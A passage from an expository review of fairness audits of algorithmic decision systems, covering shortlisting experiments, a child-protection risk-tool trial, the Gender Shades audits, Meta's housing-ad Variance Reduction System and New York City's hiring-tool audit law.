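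An auditor checking the suitability ranking would have found almost equal visibility, but the resulting shortlists had an impact ratio of only about 0.88 for non-Europeans. The auditor might have objected to the positive-action ranking, even though it produced nearly equal shortlists. Where people relied less on rank, the discriminatory and positive-action rankings led to almost the same results.

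Participants shortlisted recent migrants least often. They chose 12% of non-Europeans with foreign employers and schools, compared with 18% of non-Europeans with local ones and 17% of Europeans. Part of this gap may come from wording rather than prejudice against foreign institutions, because the migrants' profiles also described their experience in less common terms, and raters who could not see names or institutions still scored them slightly lower. An employer could address that part by making the software recognise synonyms, but not by adjusting the ranking's demographic balance.

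An earlier study, *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), found that fair rankings generally helped underrepresented candidates, but the benefit depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles. How recruiters use a ranking may also matter. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares lists made by recruiters, by an AI and by the two together. According to a summary by NERDS, the research group behind the study, recruiters' lists were fairer to women and men than the AI's, and the combined lists were fairest of all. It helped when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions before searching for more people themselves. The study followed candidates only until a recruiter contacted them.

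### The child-protection trial

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, went further by using hospital records to follow children. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide together which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they choose about 30%. A risk tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of being placed in foster care within two years. That chance is about 48% for a child who scores 20. The tool relies mostly on the household's past contact with child-protection services and does not use race, ethnicity or the new allegation.

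Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households with a total of 4,681 children to two groups. Teams could see the scores for one group but not the other, and a household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The trial tested access to a tool, not an audit or a correction. Every team with access saw the same version, so the results cannot show whether a fairer version would have done better.

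The next table gives the average number of hospital visits per child. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Type of visit | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
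| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. The margin of error for injuries runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index that combines the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures before the trial but not this way of combining them, and a simpler count of visits gave a p-value of 0.100. The tool probably did protect some children, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. (The study is also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team developed the tool.)

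The teams achieved this without following the scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams also wrote about siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score had less work to do piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation. If so, a tool can improve decisions even when a − b is close to zero, and a study that measured only whether workers followed the score would miss the benefit.

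The evidence on disadvantaged groups is promising but weak. Without the tool, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had more of these hospital visits than other children. Access to the tool shrank these gaps by an estimated 50% to 80%, but the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software error.

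They also found that, among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children when the tool wasn't used. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

Grimon and Mills calculated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Hispanic and low-income children would have faced more investigations than they did when workers decided without the tool. The workers' judgment apparently kept the disparity in scores from carrying over into investigations.

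### Overrides that narrow a gap and overrides that widen it

Observational evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a similar tool, supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and others that compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The workers' overrides narrowed the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20% to 9%. The study didn't assign cases at random, and a smaller gap doesn't prove that workers overrode the tool in the right cases. Lee and colleagues also cite a study by De-Arteaga and others that provides some support for the workers' judgment. Child-welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow the tool's score when it displayed an incorrect one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

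In Kentucky, overrides had the opposite effect. A bail reform there used risk scores to recommend a decision, which judges could override. Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation with a harsher decision more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. An audit of the scores would not have detected this, because the overrides caused it.

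One possible explanation is that the child-welfare workers had useful information that the tool lacked. Schechtman and colleagues found signs of similar expertise among advisors at Georgia State University, who used automated warnings to help struggling students. About two-thirds of the advisors' interventions plausibly drew on facts outside the algorithm's data, such as money problems or career plans, although the statistical test can only suggest such expertise, not prove it. Students in the programme were also more likely to graduate, but the programme included intensive advising as well as the warnings. None of the ten other institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit.

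Extra information can't be the whole explanation, since judges also know things about a defendant that a risk score leaves out. Whether anyone reviews the overrides may matter more. Researchers found Allegheny's 20% and 9% and Kentucky's harsher departures only by comparing recommendations with decisions for each group. An organisation that keeps records of both could make the same comparison.

### Whether a fairness label changes how people use a system

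A clean audit could make users less careful if they think it means the system no longer needs checking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested a closely related idea in 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that involved repaying money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The third had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither, and the researchers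 told this group that relying on it ensured they did not discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

The advice still had some effect. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those given the fair AI still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. Those given the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. This is evidence against another worry, that biased people would use an unbiased score as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

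The result is mildly reassuring about false confidence, because a promise of fairness did not make people defer to the system. But the warning about the generic AI did not make them more cautious either, so they may have paid little attention to either message. The two AIs also gave different advice, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the label. And the label was a statement by the researchers, not a certificate from an auditor.

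Gaudeul and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the advice but not how carefully they checked it, so their experiment is weak evidence on whether audits create false confidence. A more direct test would give everyone the same recommendations, including some planted errors, show an audit certificate to a random half, and count how many errors each half caught.

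## Tests of commercial products after an audit or a settlement

In most of the experiments so far, researchers made the corrections themselves. To learn whether companies correct the products they sell, outsiders have to test them. Researchers did this with face-analysis software after a public audit, and with the advertising system that Meta, Facebook's owner, had to change after a lawsuit.

### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

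In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit, Gender Shades, tested how accurately software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) classified people in photographs as men or women. The photographs showed members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. A developer could easily miss such a problem when testing a product on some widely used collections of faces, in which only about 23% of the people were women and about 5% had darker skin.

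Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies the results in December 2017, with the names removed, and named the companies publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within seven months. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the new versions on the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

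| Product | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7% |

At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, though IBM's product still misclassified about 17% of them. The gaps narrowed without any loss of accuracy for lighter-skinned men, whose error rates were already low, and the products became more accurate overall.

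The companies did not have the audit's portraits of politicians, so they could not train on them. But the published audit contained enough information to rebuild the collection, and IBM tested the new version of its product on a replica. Some products may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on other pictures.

### Whether naming the companies made the difference

The results for Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were closer to the named companies' results from 2017 than to those from 2018. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, they should have been similar to the 2018 results. This suggests that being named made a difference.

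The comparison does not prove that the first audit caused the companies it named to improve, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Their change since then is therefore unknown and can't be compared with the change at the named companies. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, for example, its fall to 31% would be about as large, in percentage points, as Microsoft's. The two groups of companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen theirs partly for their market share, while Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit.

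The companies' own announcements are more direct evidence. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released their new versions, and the largest improvements were for the group the audit had highlighted. Naming several competitors at once may have added to the pressure, since a company that did nothing would compare badly with its rivals. I think the audit probably led to or hastened at least some of the changes. But attention alone was evidently not enough, because Kairos had publicly taken the criticism seriously and still had a gap of 22.5 points, though it was a small company and may have needed more time.

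### Better gender classification and less harm

A wrong guess about someone's gender can be insulting, but how much it harms them depends on what the software is used for. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii sell their software to developers, who build it into other products. The two audits tested the software supplied to developers and did not examine how the finished products affected people.

Improvement at one task also may not carry over to another. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, reported tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. One task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. They were often most common for African American women. A false match can let a stranger unlock an account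 or make an innocent person a suspect.

These results show that large gaps remained common in the industry, but not whether the gaps had shrunk since Gender Shades. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST had not measured demographic differences in its regular tests of these products before then. If the audit helped to change that, it may have had a wider effect through NIST than through the new versions of three products, because NIST now measures these differences for every company that submits its software.

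Companies can also use an audit's method to make a product look better than it is. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers for which the software's confidence score was above 99%, which left out many of the hard cases. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy for all demographic groups, using a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this accuracy claim did not address the lawsuits over where Clearview had obtained its pictures of faces.

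Correcting a product's bias can also cause harm. To make its data more diverse, IBM built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr without the users' consent. A more accurate product may also attract more customers, including some who use it to watch people. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the software to the police, at least temporarily. Any reduction in harm from those decisions came from less use of the software rather than better accuracy.

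### How Meta's system changes who sees an advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Meta's software then selects which of those people see it. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes earlier audits that found this second step skewed who saw housing and job ads by race and gender, even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience.

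In 2019, Meta settled a lawsuit brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. It restricted advertisers' choices and modified a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's customers. An outside audit later found that the modified tool was still biased. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law.

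In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using the tool for housing advertisements and to build a Variance Reduction System. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

The system counts each appearance of an advertisement on someone's screen as one *impression*, even if that person has seen it before. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the people eligible to see the advertisement received in the past 30 days. Its *delivery ratio* is its share of the impressions of that advertisement alone.

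The eligible ratio therefore gives more weight to people who use Meta's platforms heavily. Suppose an advertiser's audience consists of 100 men who each saw 200 advertisements last month and 100 women who each saw 300. The men's eligible ratio is 20,000 / 50,000 = 40%, even though half the audience is male.

*Variance* has a special meaning here. It is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

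variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, but the eligible ratio is 50% for each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the eligible ratio, a tenth of the impressions would have to go to men instead of women. Halving the sum avoids counting those impressions twice.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race (Black, Hispanic, white or other) from their surname and zip code. Mistakes in these estimates can make a gap between racial groups look smaller than it is, because they count some members of one group in another.

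When the measured variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids. Each time a space for an advertisement opens on someone's screen, Meta holds an automatic auction between the advertisements aimed at that person. The one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. In an invented example, a housing advertisement has a bid of $2, an estimated action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.12, so it loses to a rival with 0.14. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.3, the total value becomes 0.15 and the housing advertisement wins. When the viewer resembles people who have already received more than their share, the system can use a multiplier below 1 to make the advertisement less likely to win.

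The part of the software that decides whether to raise or lower a bid does not receive the viewer's race or gender. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer to predict which change would reduce the gap. Advertisers usually set only a total budget and leave the bidding to Meta, so they don't see the multiplier or its effect on what they pay.

### What the reviewer could check

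The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays at or below a threshold, so individual advertisements may exceed the threshold. The next table gives the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Measure | Target | Result |
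|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 0.10 or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 0.05 or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance of 0.10 or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance of 0.05 or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The targets rose in steps during 2023. For example, the race target at the 0.10 threshold rose from 72.2% in April to 81.0% by the end of December.

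Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. It received impression totals by group for each housing advertisement, recalculated the variances, and got the same coverage figures as Meta. It also ran Meta's method on artificial data. When it counted every advertisement with doubtful data as a failure, Meta still met all the targets.

Guidehouse checked the calculation carefully but could not establish whether the totals were right, because it had no records of individual users or impressions from the period and ran no test advertisements. Meta also added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, so an outsider who found a discrepancy would struggle to tell whether the noise had caused it.

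The firm received no information about costs either. The settlement let it request only the additional data it needed to verify the coverage targets, which did not include costs.

Another concern is that the audited company pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them instead of the firm they audited. Nothing suggests that Guidehouse's figures were wrong, but a check by someone Meta did not pay was worthwhile.

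### An outside test

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination by buying advertisements as ordinary customers. They ran two copies of each advertisement for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 per copy, and declared one copy a housing advertisement to switch the system on for it. None of the advertisements was actually about housing, because Meta may reject undeclared housing advertisements.

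The researchers used six advertisements: two for universities and one each for insurance, a financial product, golf and a hair product. They expected Meta to show the hair product advertisement mainly to Black women. They tested each advertisement for race and for gender on three different audiences, which made 36 pairs. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so for the race tests the researchers took Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from where the advertisement appeared.

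The system clearly reduced the racial gaps. The variance for race was above 0.10 in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it the variance was below 0.10 in all of them and below 0.05 in 15. The gender gaps were smaller to begin with, and the variance was already below 0.05 in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the copies with the system on. This step looks circular, because it meant those copies were bound to look fairly close to the target on average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Meta had matched more of the white voters than of the Black voters to real accounts, and the matched audience was about 43% Black, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%.

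On average, the copies with the system on also reached 9.82% fewer people, and each person reached cost 12.02% more. Because the budgets were fixed, these two figures largely measure the same loss.

The two copies went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, but they may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers. The housing label also brings other restrictions, though both copies had the same targeting. A $20, one-day campaign may also differ from a landlord's month-long campaign, especially because the system took a few hours to start working. The result is good evidence that the system can raise costs, but the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary housing advertisements.

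A 10% loss can still leave the disadvantaged group better off. Suppose that, without the system, a housing advertisement reaches 300 Black and 700 white people, and that the eligible ratios are 42% and 58%. For simplicity, assume everyone sees the advertisement equally often. If the system matches those ratios but reaches only 902 people, about 379 will be Black and 523 white. That is 79 more Black people and 177 fewer white people than without the system.

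In other cases, both groups can lose, which is called levelling down. Imana and colleagues looked for this in the six pairs that used the hair-product advertisement, and in four of them the advertisement reached fewer people in both groups. They later corrected an error in the published figures for men and reported that it did not affect their conclusions. The result shows that Meta's system permits levelling down, but since Black users and women were the favoured groups for this advertisement, it does not show that Black users see fewer housing advertisements because of levelling down.

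### What the targets leave out

Levelling down is possible because the targets apply to shares of impressions and do not require the total to stay the same. Halving everyone's impressions would not change the variance.

Counting impressions instead of people can also hide a disparity, so Imana and colleagues recommend measuring the variance in people reached. In their example, an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, the variance in impressions is zero, even though the advertisement reached 100 men and only one woman.

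Coverage also counts every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. The target of 81% for race lets Meta leave 19% of advertisements above the threshold, which could be the ones with the most impressions. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms that the researchers analyzed, the top 19% accounted for 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. Meta could therefore in principle meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta chose advertisements this way. Guidehouse could have checked, since it had the number of impressions for each advertisement.

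The voluntary extension to jobs and credit seems to have been weaker. When the researchers declared the hair-product advertisement as a housing advertisement, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. The test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but the difference is large, and Meta had no binding target for jobs or credit. The settlement did not cover education, although *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* raises the same concern about it.

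Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 budgets and ran separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. One likely reason is that the software could look for the cheapest viewers within each group, without outbidding other advertisers to correct a gap.

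A landlord could not copy this method. The researchers knew each voter's race and sex from public records, while the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by those characteristics. Meta would have to divide the budgets itself, using its own estimates of race and sex, and equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of viewers. The experiment does show that at least some of the extra cost of reaching a fairer audience comes from the way Meta built its system and could be avoided.

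### The case for the system and its status in 2026

Meta and the Justice Department can fairly say that the system did what they had agreed it would do. Writing for Meta, Cormican (2022) said in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that the system was meant to make the people who see a housing advertisement more closely reflect the eligible audience. The paired campaigns support the claim that it did. When the two sides agreed on the coverage targets in January 2023, the Justice Department called the agreement "a pivotal step" in holding Meta accountable and stressed that a court would oversee compliance. The new settlement improved on the 2019 one by setting numerical targets that Meta could fail to meet.

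Meta also promised more broadly that it was committed to "broadening opportunities for marginalized communities" (quoted in Grice, 2022, *DOJ Reaches Settlement With Facebook Parent Over Alleged Fair Housing Violation*). The evidence that it has done this is much weaker. Nobody has measured whether more Black or Hispanic people applied for homes, let alone got them, because of the system. If a landlord's budget reaches fewer people overall, the effect on any group depends on how skewed the advertisement was to begin with.

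The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no extension as of November 2025. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system kept running after June 27. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the June 28 and August 1, 2026 versions of Meta's help page on housing, job and financial advertisements and found that only two sentences had changed. The rules for advertisers therefore seem to have stayed much the same, but this does not show whether Meta still adjusts the bids.

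A company may not keep up a costly correction when nobody is checking. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, where patients found the wards cleaner in periods when inspections took place. Meta, however, had been willing to extend a weaker form of its system to jobs and credit without a court order. An outsider could find out what happened by repeating the paired campaigns, which need only an ordinary advertising account. The original 36 pairs had a combined budget of $1,440.

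## Records of audited hiring tools in use

Hiring software is harder to test from outside than Facebook advertising, where anyone can buy an ad and check roughly who receives it. The software's recommendations go to the employer, and rejected applicants rarely learn whether a person or a program was responsible. Researchers have therefore used one vendor's database of past recommendations, the audits that employers in New York City have to publish, and the files of a public employment agency. The vendor had corrected its models before using them, and auditors had tested the New York tools, so those first two sources can show what bias remains after correction or auditing.

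### Four million applications to pymetrics employers

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the database of pymetrics, the vendor that has job applicants play online games. The database covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto publication.

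For each client, pymetrics collected the game results of at least 50 people already in the job and trained a model to distinguish them from random people in its database. An applicant therefore scores well by playing like the current staff. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and the model's inputs do not include race. But if the staff come mainly from one group, and that group plays some games a little differently on average, the model can still learn to score its members higher.

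Pymetrics had a policy of correcting each model to prevent adverse impact. In 2021, auditors it had commissioned inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training for this purpose. The company's own researchers later compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap that would call for scrutiny under US rules.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the applications. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were higher. They then tested each position separately, because the American guidelines apply to individual jobs.

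| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Estimated lost recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

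A position counts here only if it fails both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. The last column is an estimate of how many more applications pymetrics would have recommended if it had recommended the group in those positions at the same rate as the most selected group. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one such position.

Gaps between men and women were rare, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. Groups defined by both race and gender fared worse. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, and those with adverse impact on Black men received 35% of Black men's. Part of this increase comes from the method, because dividing people into more groups tends to raise the selection rate of the most selected group.

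### How pooling hides a gap

In the simplest case, gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two employers use the same vendor and each receives 100 applications from group X and 100 from group Y.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (X) |
| Second job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 (Y) |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

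Either gap alone would count as adverse impact, but they cancel out exactly when the figures for the two jobs are pooled. Favouring group X for the second job does not help members of that group who want the first.

Dilution explains more of what happened at pymetrics than cancellation, which can't explain much because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. In the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, their selection rate was on average 29 percentage points below that of the group with the highest rate, a loss of 11,513 recommendations out of 39,986 applications. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, that loss is about 7 points, too small to violate the four-fifths rule.

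Grouping the positions by occupation did not reveal the problem either. The pooled ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Fewer than a quarter of the 82 positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications, so a vendor that checked each position could see which ones to address first.

### Whether the correction failed

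The 2021 inspection and the later records are compatible. The inspectors looked at how pymetrics had trained its models, while the database records what the models recommended for real applicants. The inspectors also examined only seven models, a small sample of the 555 in the database. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact, a random selection of seven would include no positions with adverse impact about 46% of the time.

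Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not establish why the gaps appeared. The gaps may have appeared because the people pymetrics used to check a model differed from those who later applied for the job. The fairness corrections for X-ray models often failed in new hospitals for a similar reason.

The study does not show whether the correction reduced adverse impact, because it did not run uncorrected models on the same applicants. Those models could have had adverse impact in 30% of positions. The study also does not show how human screeners would have treated these applicants. The nearest comparison it offers is an experiment by Kline and others, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. But Kline's applicants were equally qualified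 by design, whereas an impact ratio does not account for qualifications, so the 7% and the 10.6% measure different things.

Missing data add to the uncertainty. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, that left 772 of the 1,746 positions. The researchers expect the true number of affected applications to be higher than their count, which seems right because they counted none from the untested positions. But the rate in those positions could be higher or lower than 10.6%, especially if employers who allow the question differ from those who don't.

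Chance is a smaller problem. Hundreds of tests will produce some gaps by luck, and before any adjustment for this, 136 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. A standard correction reduced that number to 82. It aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, or roughly four of the 82.

The database has no data on job performance, so it can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done well, or whether another model could have served the employers equally well with a smaller gap. Both questions matter for assessing harm. The second also matters in court, because adverse impact alone does not make an employer's conduct illegal.

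### Rejected by every employer

When many employers buy hiring tools from one vendor, the same applicant can also be rejected repeatedly. Comparing results between groups will not reveal this, since the rejected applicants may come from every group.

pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so a bad session could follow someone from one employer to the next for most of a year. In 42 cases, employers even shared the same model, which made a second application pointless. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all. If every decision had been an independent draw at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected every time, though only 522 people did so, which makes about 21 individuals.

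Any competent screening would produce some repeated rejections, because a person who is poorly suited to one job may be poorly suited to similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues argue that using a single vendor makes the problem worse, and point out that repeated rejections in Kline's experiment were no more common than chance would predict. I don't find that comparison very persuasive. Kline's résumés were meant to be equally appealing, so there was little reason for any of them to be rejected everywhere.

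Their simulation is more informative. They had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

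### New York City's audit law

pymetrics arranged its own checks. New York City made them compulsory with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and which Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe as the first such requirement for commercial hiring systems anywhere. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

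The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination law would still apply. Publishing the results is meant to lead companies to choose fairer software, both because applicants will avoid employers with bad results and because those employers risk lawsuits.

Several details of the law weaken the audits. One is that it covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. As a result, one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not.

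For tools that give a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or about 0.43.

The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Bommasani and colleagues interpret the city's worked example as merging all the data across positions and employers. An audit done this way could miss the kind of gap they found at pymetrics.

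### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues, who had examined 13 different reports a year earlier, found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two results are compatible, because reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios on average. If 2.3% of ratios were low and these were spread randomly across reports, about half of reports that size would contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing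 men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with low ratios, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some of their low ratios are probably due to small group sizes.

Auditors are allowed to use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In a large enough sample, random scores will show little or no gap between groups, however the real tool treats people. Others used test data that produced equal selection rates for every group, and one audit based only on test data came with a traffic-light dashboard on which every result was green.

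Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but readers often couldn't tell which employer's applicants they were. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. The rules allow shared data, so this may have been legitimate, but someone applying to JetBlue could not learn from the audit how the tool had treated other JetBlue applicants. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job involved in 62% of the audits.

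They also found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those included. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group might really have had. If x people have no recorded group, and all of them belong to the group in question, then

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x).

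In an invented audit, a tool advanced 480 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, so the reported impact ratio for women is 0.96. That ratio excludes another 300 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 300 were women, the women's rate would be 36.9% (480/1,300) if the tool rejected them all and 60% (780/1,300) if it advanced them all. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.74 and 1.20.

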